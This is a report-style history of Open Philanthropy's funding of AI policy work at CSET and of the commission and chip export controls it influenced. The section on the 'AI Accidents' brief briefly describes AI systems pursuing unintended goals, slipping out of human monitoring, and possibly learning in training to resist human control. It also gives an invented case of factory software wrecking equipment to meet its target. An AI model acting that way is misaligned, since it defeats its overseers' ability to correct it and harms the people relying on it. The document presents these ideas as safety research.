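Advice is the hardest thing to trace, because it may cost nothing beyond a salary. Toner's conversations with policymakers while she worked at Open Philanthropy may have mattered more than some of the grants in the table, or not at all, but no grant database would record them.

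### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna were also among the earliest investors in Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, after the first CSET grant, so the stake cannot explain that grant. But when Open Philanthropy made its first gifts to RAND in 2023, the couple funded most of Open Philanthropy's work and owned part of a company that AI policy would affect. Moskovitz was for a time a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

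In early 2025 the couple transferred the stake to a non-profit so they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

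Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the stake at $500 million when they transferred it, though an aggregator is weak evidence for this figure. The New York Times put its value in the billions by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company listed at $1.5 trillion and was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading. At that price, even a thousandth of Anthropic would be worth $1.6 billion. A more exact estimate would require the number of shares, which the Times did not give.

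The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but not every conflict of interest. If the unnamed non-profit still holds the shares and pays for AI policy work, it will have more money to give when Anthropic does well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what those companies were worth.

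The dependence could soon become much greater. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees will be able to sell or donate most of their shares from spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI policy, but Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new money. Coefficient Giving, which has so far relied mostly on a Facebook fortune, may end up relying on money made in AI to fund advice on how to govern AI.

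### The grants beside the industry's political spending

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on political money, but much of its count covers gifts that super PACs must disclose by law. The count excludes lobbying and stops in September.

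The industry therefore spent more on one set of elections than the $139 million in policy grants made over about eight years. The comparison is loose because the money paid for different things. A super PAC, for instance, has little reason to pay an analyst to study Chinese procurement contracts for a year. The $180 million also came from more than one side, since the donors included both Anthropic and OpenAI.

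Groups that want more regulation of AI now also raise money for politics. In July 2026, one of them, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

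## How CSET's publications joined security arguments to catastrophic risk

CSET set out to influence officials through research. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner recalls that when the founders described an organisation devoted to emerging technology and national security, they got replies such as "A whole organization? Like, four people?" Security officials in Washington already worried about the rise of China. Open Philanthropy hoped they would also come to worry about accidents and arms races, and several of CSET's early authors tried to connect these concerns.

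Security framing means presenting AI policy as a matter of national security and competition between states. Supporters hope it will reach the people best placed to prevent a catastrophe, while critics think it makes one more likely.

### What CSET studied and how

CSET's staff began in 2019 by studying the ingredients of progress in AI. In an interview published in November 2025, Toner told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that they did a lot of work on skilled people and some on data and semiconductors. The research on talent led to work on immigration, which Toner considered the main policy area that advances in AI should affect, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. Wiblin and Harris disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. The semiconductor researchers looked for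 chokepoints, steps in a supply chain that only a few firms or countries control, and their reports became the most disputed part of CSET's work.

Other staff studied China's armed forces and technology companies. In 2022 CSET reported that the Chinese military depended on American technology and advanced factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. The CyberAI team examined how AI applications can fail and how states compete in cyberspace, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2022). Hewlett is not an effective altruist foundation, but like CSET's founding donors, it funded research that combined safety and geopolitics.

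CSET belongs to a university but has no tenured academics and does not write for academic journals. Its data science team keeps large datasets on research papers, financial flows and job postings, and CSET has its own translators for Chinese documents. Analysts can use the data on papers for bibliometric studies, counting publications to see, for example, which countries and institutions are most active in a field.

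The 2025 study of Chinese military contracts combined data analysis with translation. Analysts used the tenders to identify which organisations supplied AI to the armed forces. Besides giant state-owned companies, they found universities with no traditional links to defence, and smaller, newer firms. These findings help in assessing "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of bringing its defence sector and private companies together. The tenders are much less useful for judging how carefully an army tests what it buys, which matters more for the accidents that Open Philanthropy feared.

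### Accidents without superintelligence

CSET's staff usually wrote for officials in short briefs that ended with recommendations. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, took about twenty pages to explain how AI fails and what the government could do about it. They sorted failures into three types, using a scheme from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory:

- In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction.
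- In a specification failure, a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
- In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running.

Arnold and Toner illustrated these types with twelve invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real incidents. The one closest to the funder's fears concerns an American missile defence system that can fire interceptors without waiting for human approval. When unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, the system mistakes it for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. Nobody in the scenario wants a war, and better deterrence would not have prevented it. Danzig had made this point in *Technology Roulette*.

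Armed forces operate the AI in only one other scenario, in which insurgents trick an American targeting system into identifying school buses as enemy vehicles. The remaining ten are civilian and involve, for example, driverless taxis, power stations and an airliner. In one of them, managers tell the software running a chip factory to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the chip-making machines by overheating them, because a line with nothing to package can't have an outage, and the company goes bankrupt. Karnofsky had described this kind of accident in 2016, but on a larger scale.

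The brief also mentioned that an AI system might learn during training to resist human control. But it did not discuss superintelligence or human extinction, and an official could accept all of it without believing that either was possible. It used terms from engineering and accident investigation, such as reliability, near misses, testing, and standards.

In the brief, Arnold and Toner treated competition mainly as a cause of accidents. They listed it first among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely, arguing that companies and armed forces that fear falling behind will cut corners on testing and training. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under extreme time pressure to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. In a note, they quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who had wondered how the United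 States would respond if rivals' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

Their recommendations were modest. They wanted more money for safety research, a national testbed for stress-testing public and private systems, and a shared record of AI accidents like the one American investigators keep for aviation. They also wanted the United States to work with its allies on safety, and suggested that preventing accidents could be an opportunity to engage with China. Danzig had gone further and wanted to help opponents control their own systems.

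### Competition and unintended escalation

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, which CSET published in December 2019, Imbrie and Kania accepted that China and Russia were strategic competitors of the United States. They wanted the United States to promote innovation, protect sensitive technology and secure its supply chains, but they also asked how it could compete without getting into a war by accident.

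Their main fear was that armed forces would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to gain an advantage. One example was Poseidon, a self-navigating underwater drone with a nuclear warhead that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. They also warned that opposing AI systems might interact in ways nobody could predict and escalate a small clash. They described these dangers using the terms "inadvertent escalation" and "strategic stability", which their readers knew from the theory of nuclear deterrence. The second means, roughly, that neither side sees a reason to strike first.

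In their brief, Imbrie and Kania proposed that the great powers tell each other more about their policies and capabilities, correct misperceptions and agree on safeguards. CSET's three founding goals had not included cooperation with rivals, so the brief is good evidence that its staff interpreted those goals broadly. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* made a more practical suggestion, that officials could add AI safety to the existing American talks with China and Russia on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, since armed forces tend to assume the worst about each other.

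The authors acknowledged that joint safety work could prevent accidents but could also make a rival's AI more reliable, and so help that rival deploy military systems sooner. They did not try to resolve this, and left the question of how much each country cares about safety for later research. More recently, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argued that the risks and benefits vary from one area of safety research to another. If that is right, officials should judge each proposal separately rather than treat all cooperation with suspicion.

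CSET's researchers also studied talk of an arms race as a problem in itself. For *Mainframes*, they searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that described AI as a race between countries or companies. They sorted each use by whether it served to explain the world, argue for a change, or criticise the idea of a race. Most writers used the language to explain. In the United States, the people who most often used it to argue for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

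In May 2021 Imbrie and three CSET colleagues extended the search to more than seven million articles and compared the race frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2020 journalists used the race frame about as often as the other three combined. The team feared this could undermine international work on testing and safety. But more than 95% of the articles contained none of the four frames, so most readers of news about AI companies probably did not read about a race.

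In the outlets covered by *Mainframes*, the share of AI articles using the race frame peaked in 2015, four years before CSET opened. CSET therefore did not introduce the frame to Washington. Newspaper articles cannot show whether its staff encouraged it in private briefings.

*Mainframes* called American leadership in strategic areas of AI "an important policy objective" just before warning that belief in an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. The two positions are consistent if a country can stay ahead without racing, but a rival that sees the leader pulling away may not notice the difference between leading and racing.

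### The case for the security framing

Security officials have power and money. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and even a small share of that would pay for a lot of testing. These officials will also decide whether to allow the most dangerous uses of AI, such as connecting it to missile defences, so anyone who wants to prevent the Bering Strait scenario has to persuade them.

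Defence planners are used to thinking about disasters that have never happened. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first formal risk analyses to the Cold War, when work on systems such as nuclear weapons and reactors helped set the levels of risk by which people still judge defence technology. CNAS (2024) argued that public debate about AI had split between present-day bias and speculation about human extinction, and overlooked catastrophic risks to national security. Defence planners are an obvious audience for warnings about those risks. However, *Safety Co-Option* also calls for democratic deliberation about how much harm from AI people should accept, which officials working largely in secret are poorly placed to provide.

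The third advantage is political. Toner told 80,000 Hours that one of the few things people in Washington could agree on in recent years was essentially "China bad". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret that attaching the word China to a proposal would get it done. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that support from both parties was crucial, and praised proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, including the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose title presents safety rules as a way of staying ahead.

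In 2019 Toner argued, as Wiblin and Harris record, that people with slightly different priorities could do a lot of good simply by being present when officials made decisions. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy, who by one biographer's account changed the discussion during the Cuban missile crisis because he thought more about civilians than others did. This is a reasonable case for training people to work in government, but it depends on them keeping their priorities among colleagues whose job is to outdo China.

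### Superiority and the race with China

Officials may accept the argument about competition and ignore the one about safety. In 2019 Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. She said that AI was a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that most AI research spread freely on the internet, and that treating AI as a "widget" to lock inside American borders would lead to mistakes. In 2024 the same commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Toner was one of many witnesses and can hardly be blamed for the recommendation, but it suggests that a careful warning can achieve little once an audience is focused on winning.

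A coalition united by hostility to China can also disagree about what it is trying to achieve. Toner described this problem in the debate over chip exports. Officials first justified controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, then by citing the danger of China building very advanced AI. Later David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning as a larger market share for American chips, so beating China could also be a reason to lift the controls and sell more chips.

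Companies have also used the rivalry with China to argue against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become questions of national survival, and regulation becomes very hard to defend. Transformer reports that in 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Defenders of CSET can answer that businesses would have said this anyway. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, before CSET existed, that restrictions on American innovation would help Chinese competitors. But a think tank that treats the rivalry as real still gives such claims some respectability, even when its own reports call for more testing.

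In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers for the United States in racing China to AGI. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might lead to war, because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win, or one could fear that the balance was about to shift against it. Third, developers might skimp on safety in their hurry and lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. Only the third danger is new, and they think it could threaten human survival. They also think China does not yet appear set on reaching superintelligence first, so American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win.

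Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, goes further in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" that many of its promoters profit from, and says the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The article in *Transformer*, based on a paper he co-wrote, adds that the Chinese government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and that the state has not gathered the country's computing power for one large effort. *Transformer* lists CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, though it gives much more space to technology companies. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which lends some support to Berger and Oehlsen's statement that they fund people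 who disagree with them.

The evidence about Chinese plans is persuasive but doesn't settle the matter. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans. More importantly, two armed forces can frighten each other into a war with ordinary AI. Rendall and colleagues propose safety work at home and cooperation abroad, which is close to what Imbrie and Kania recommended in 2019. These scholars therefore disagree less with CSET's writing on safety than with how American leaders have used the rivalry. Similar doubts have spread beyond academia. A former Japanese foreign minister and two French envoys contributed to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School that rejects the idea that one superpower must lose the contest.

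### Jacobin's charge and the question of motives

The socialist magazine Jacobin blamed CSET more directly. In February 2024, its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* claimed that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the White House to push a hawkish agenda "by casting the development of AI as the new arms race". This misdescribes what CSET published about arms races. Imbrie and Kania doubted the idea of an AI arms race in CSET's first year, and Toner called it premature. Some conservatives, including Erwin in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, believe the opposite of Jacobin's charge.

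Jacobin's criticism is stronger on policy than on rhetoric. Toner told 80,000 Hours that controls on chipmaking equipment could slow China's efforts to build its own supply chain and give the United States and its allies "a significant strategic advantage". That is an argument for technological superiority, the goal that Open Philanthropy had accused officials of overvaluing. She defended these controls by saying they probably did little extra harm to relations, since China had assumed from at least 2015 that America would try something similar. She was less sure about the controls on chips themselves.

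Jacobin's critic returned to the subject after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, jacobkdavis (2025) argued that people from CSET had bet on computing power as the key to AI and, by cutting off Chinese researchers' supply of chips, had pushed them to find more efficient methods. Investors who made the same bet lost money when Nvidia's shares fell, but the policy advisers had no similar loss, and voters could not remove them. This point about accountability holds even if the chip controls turn out to have worked, and it applies to most think tanks.

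CSET's staff evidently did not all hold one view. The same essay mentions Jack Corrigan, a CSET analyst who warned in December 2024 against concentrating on AI that needs enormous computing power, but dismisses his dissent as late and insincere. That seems unfair, because by the essay's account Corrigan had been arguing for a strategy based on talent since 2021. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, also of CSET, co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*.

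The suspicion of hidden motives is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy cared about AI mainly because it might transform the world and escape human control. Arnold and Toner wrote for officials about taxis, turbines and missile defence, and gave that larger fear one sentence. Their recommendations, and technical claims such as whether glare can fool a sensor, can be judged without knowing their motives. But a reader who knew what Open Philanthropy believed might wonder why CSET had chosen these subjects over others.

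### People whom AI harms now

Other critics object to the emphasis on future catastrophe, whether or not the argument involves China. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts theoretical dangers with present suffering, such as automated weapons used against neighbourhoods. On this view, talk of existential risk draws money and regulation towards hypothetical systems, and governments set up task forces on the most advanced AI while workers and people under surveillance depend on outdated laws.

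The first scenario in CSET's *AI Accidents* is a skin cancer app that performs badly on dark skin and so contributes to hundreds of deaths among Black patients. Arnold and Toner also cited wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition and a racially biased algorithm that many hospitals used. CSET's researchers later classified more than 200 real incidents by type of harm and drew on them for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. A shared record of accidents would help victims of a faulty hospital algorithm as much as a missile crew.

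This answers the charge that CSET ignored present harms, but not the complaint about priorities. Security officials have little authority over hospitals or employers, and an organisation that exists to advise them will mostly produce work they can use. The people most at risk from a biased algorithm need help from other parts of government.

### Whether the funder changed its mind

In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and that single-minded pursuit of it could make the worst risks much worse. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was very important for democracies to "maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". These positions are compatible, since a country can seek a lead without making it the only goal. The 2025 essay still listed accidental escalation among the main dangers and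 supported research into international coordination.

The emphasis changed, however. The 2019 page never said that an American lead was desirable, and the 2025 essay did not repeat the warning about superiority. In the essay, the race that squeezes out safety was between companies. The essay also noted that governments, especially those of the United States and China, had made AI competitiveness a priority since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

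The new position drew on the funder's older thinking. In 2020, Muehlhauser had already worried that strict Western rules might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. On that view, a democratic lead improves safety by giving careful developers time to take precautions. But the time only helps if they use it, and a government that has promised to stay ahead will find it hard to slow down. Berger and Oehlsen did not explain how large a lead would be enough, or what a country should do if keeping its lead meant deploying systems before anyone had tested them properly.

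## CSET and the National Security Commission on AI, from the public record

CSET's director also sat on the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) while CSET's researchers were writing their first briefs. Congress created the temporary, purely advisory commission in August 2018, as part of the annual defence act, to advise Congress and the president on how the United States should develop AI for national security and defence.

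The commission had 15 members. The secretaries of defence and commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees appointed them, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which later sued the commission. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work was his deputy. Yll Bajraktari ran the staff, which included 29 researchers. The commission's *Staff List* gives a military rank for three of them.

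The commission issued an interim report in late 2019 and made recommendations every few months in 2020. CSET counted 35 in the July report, and Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020) counted 66 in October's. The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report was about 750 pages long. The commission closed in October 2021.

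### Matheny's seat and other links

CSET's work had hardly begun when Matheny became a commissioner, so he did not owe his seat to it. But Open Philanthropy's founding grant gave a sitting commissioner a large research staff working on many of the questions the commission was studying. Matheny was still a member in October 2020, when the commission published its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*. CSET announced his move to the White House a week after the commission voted on its final report.

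The commission also used CSET's research. The section on protecting technology in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) cites CSET papers in four endnotes, two on chipmaking equipment and two on how China acquires foreign technology and talent. The first source in the matching chapter of the final report, NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, is CSET's translation of a Chinese government strategy. These citations show that the commission's staff read CSET's work and relied on it for facts, but not that CSET changed anyone's mind.

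The commission thanked about 60 outside contributors without explaining what any of them contributed. They included Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, who wrote CSET's 2019 brief on safety among great powers. The commission's staff list includes an intern named Alexander Mann, and CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* lists an Alexander W. Mann as a co-author of CSET's April 2020 technical report on AI chips. They are probably the same person, but the commission gave no affiliations, so this is an inference from the name.

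Other links between CSET and the commission are weaker than they might seem. *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020) lists four witnesses who testified for the commission to a House subcommittee in September 2020, and Matheny is not among them. The commission's director of operations later joined the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded, according to SCSP's *Who We Are*. Christopher McGuire, who led research at the commission, joined the Biden administration, as did Matheny and several of his CSET colleagues. Schmidt's gift to CSET came in 2025, years after the commission closed.

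### Controls on chipmaking equipment

CSET and the commission match most closely on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Nikon of Japan are the only makers of the next best kind, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines.

In December 2019, Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, called lithography the main chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips (Khan 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*). He thought that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could together keep China dependent on imported chips by restricting exports of lithography machines. Many of these exports already required licences, but governments often granted them. In an endnote, Khan suggested a policy of "presumptive denial", which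 meant refusing most or all applications. He presented this as an option with serious drawbacks, including lost sales, Chinese retaliation and the risk that equipment makers would move to countries without controls.

Khan soon became more definite. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if the three countries denied it the equipment. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) openly recommended presumptive denial, as did the commission that March.

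| | Khan, December 2019 | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States, Netherlands, Japan | United States and its allies | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| Equipment | EUV and ArF immersion lithography | Advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV and ArF immersion | High-end chipmaking equipment, particularly EUV and ArF immersion, and specialised EUV components |
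| Licences for China | Presumptive denial as an option | Presumptive denial | Presumptive denial |
| Materials and software | No proposal | Controls on both | No proposal |
| Alternatives or later steps | If the Dutch refuse, control deposition, etching or process control equipment with Japan | Control every equipment chokepoint except lithography | Consider other equipment, such as atomic layer etching tools, with Japan and the United Kingdom |

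The similarities are striking, but some have other explanations. The phrase "presumptive denial" did not originate with CSET, and Khan himself noted that officials already applied such a policy to many blacklisted companies, including Huawei. The Trump administration had also pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In the commission's blueprint, the endnote to the sentence recommending presumptive denial refers to that episode, not to CSET.

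The commission may also have had the general idea first. MassPoint PLLC, a law firm, quotes an earlier commission report that favoured export controls to protect American and allied advantages in chipmaking equipment. The passage seems to come from the interim report of November 2019, a month before Khan's first brief. If so, the commission did not get the idea from the published brief, though Matheny could have told his fellow commissioners about the research while it was under way.

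The last row of the table is better evidence of CSET's influence because the commission cited a CSET paper for a policy option, not just for a background fact. It supported its suggestion about atomic layer etching tools by citing page 20 of Khan's 2021 brief, which discusses controlling equipment other than lithography. CSET probably helped make the proposal more precise, but the public record does not establish that CSET persuaded the commission to make it.

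CSET also reached officials without going through the commission. On 29 July 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn, another CSET research fellow, spoke to a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. They urged stricter controls on equipment but said the United States should act only with its allies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020).

### Limits on AI chips

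CSET and the commission were more cautious about restricting the chips themselves. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* warned that restricting AI chips before chipmaking equipment would encourage other countries to build their own chip factories. Once equipment controls had worked, Khan wanted to deny China chips for purposes such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, but broadly allow sales for peaceful commercial use.

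The commission asked for less. It wanted companies selling the most powerful AI chips to China to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses, and to report their sales every quarter. It did not expect such rules to stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage the American industry. If CSET was pressing for wider limits on chips, the commission did not fully adopt its position.

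### Testing and assurance

Testing was at least as relevant to Open Philanthropy's original case for CSET, which had stressed accidents. NSCAI's *The Final Report* devotes a full chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems, with proposals on reliability, testing and evaluation, how people work with AI, leadership, and accountability.

Arnold and Toner's brief on AI accidents raised similar concerns, but CSET published it in July 2021, four months after the commission's final report. The commission had issued its own guidance on responsible AI, the "Key Considerations", a year earlier, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2020). ASME's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Releases Second Quarter Report* describes the engineering practices that the commission thought agencies needed to apply their AI principles.

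Imbrie and Kania's brief came out in time to influence the commission, and both contributed to its work. In its chapter on autonomous weapons, the commission wanted the United States to work with competitors as well as allies to reduce strategic risks, much as the brief had proposed. The chapter and the brief share a subject and a general approach, but not the kind of technical detail that the equipment proposals have in common. By 2021, many engineers and defence officials with no connection to CSET also wanted better testing.

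### The lawsuit over secrecy

Much of what outsiders know about the commission's early work comes from a lawsuit that EPIC filed on 27 September 2019, after it asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings and got neither. The commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings in its first year.

In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden rejected the government's argument that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that a body covered by that law could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their records available. On 1 June 2020, McFadden ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial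 Intelligence* that both laws applied. He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because one law covers existing documents and the other covers future meetings.

The commission deliberated in public the following month, before issuing its July recommendations. EPIC eventually obtained thousands of pages of records, and the two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

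The ruling came too late to open the meetings of 2019, when the commission seems to have first taken up chipmaking equipment. The released files include agendas, memos and working-group papers from that period, but such documents rarely record who persuaded whom. EPIC's index lists emails from five commissioners, all current or former executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, but no separate set from Matheny. This doesn't show that he was inactive, since EPIC may have been more interested in the companies. EPIC's summaries concentrate on privacy, surveillance and bias, the subjects it campaigns on, and barely cover export controls.

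### Technology companies and the Defense Department

Matheny had one of the commission's 15 votes, fewer than technology companies had. Besides Schmidt, the members included Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. Defense One described the commission as mostly private-sector technology experts.

Some of the commission's proposals would have brought these companies business. It called for $40 billion to expand AI research and development, in its view a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It also wanted the White House science office to arrange commercial cloud credits for universities doing sensitive research. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing. The commissioners may have favoured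 these measures on their merits, but they had a more obvious interest in them than CSET did.

Controls on chipmaking equipment would have cost the companies represented on the commission much less than they would have cost equipment makers. By Khan's figures, Applied Materials earned 30% of its revenue in China, and Lam Research and KLA-Tencor each earned 16%. No commissioner worked for any of the three. The corporate members may therefore have found equipment controls easier to accept than a broad ban on selling chips, whatever CSET's research concluded.

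The Defense Department was involved from the beginning. Its secretary appointed some of the commission's members, and EPIC obtained records about the department's role in setting up and funding the commission. Two members, Robert Work and Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary for acquisition, had held senior posts in the department. One of the commission's main goals was to prepare the department for widespread use of AI by 2025. Given its members, the commission would almost certainly have called for more military AI and a lead over China even if CSET had never existed.

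### What became law or policy

The commission tried to make its advice easy to adopt. It drafted legislation and executive orders, according to NSCAI's account of the final report, and approached Congress before 2021. Many of its March 2020 recommendations went into that year's House and Senate defence bills, according to DLA Piper.

Some of the commission's recommendations became law in the defence act for the 2021 financial year, especially those on recruiting and training people in AI, according to HFES's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* also reports that "several" proposals had passed. Neither gives a total, and a total would not distinguish a small training scheme from a major trade restriction. After the final report, the commission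 planned to spend six months helping the White House, Congress and the Pentagon carry out its proposals, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

The equipment controls took a different route because the government could impose them under existing export law. According to The Wire China, the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022 under rules that former CSET and commission staff had helped write, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in January 2023. By then all three countries had accepted the main idea of the commission's proposal, though the Dutch and Japanese rules remained looser than the American ones.

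The American rules also went further than the commission or CSET had recommended. They set a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips as well as for equipment. For chips, the commission had wanted only certificates and sales reports. The United States acted before its allies had agreed, which Khan and Flynn had advised against in 2020.

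## How the October 2022 chip controls were made, according to officials

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the decision to impose the 7 October 2022 chip controls. A year later Jacobin wrote that the rules gave every indication of being "carefully directed" by CSET. It based these claims on public documents and on former CSET staff's jobs in the White House.

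Officials have since described how the controls were made in interviews for two accounts. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a history from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Chivvis and Hsia warn that some of what they heard may be "self-aggrandizements", and they tried to check it against reporting from the time. Many of the officials in both accounts are anonymous, so readers often can't tell who is taking credit or shifting blame.

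### Where the chokepoints are

A chip carries billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations. Manufacturers name each chip generation by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space. In 2020 only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea could make 5 nm chips, according to Khan and Flynn, while China's SMIC had just begun making 14 nm chips in small numbers. Older chips cost more to make and run for the same amount of computing, and Khan estimated that a country without chips of 16 nm or better would pay about five times as much for its computing as one with 5 nm chips.

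A chip factory, or "fab", depends on inputs from a handful of countries. Khan identified the following chokepoints for China:

| Input | Main suppliers | What China loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | United States, with 96% of the market | The means to design advanced chips, unless it pirates the software |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands and Japan | The means to print fine circuit patterns on silicon |
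| Other chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan and others | The etching, implanting and inspection tools that a production line needs |
| Photomasks (stencils for the patterns) and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | Japan, the United States and South Korea, with Taiwan also making photomasks | Supplies that existing fabs use up or need for each new design |
| Advanced fabs | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Foreign factories to make the chips it designs |

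Khan and Flynn put the most weight on equipment. It accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building a fab, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms sold over 90% of it, while China made about 2%. They calculated that denying China the equipment to make chips at 45 nm and below would eventually cut its share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. With advanced production weighted more heavily, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

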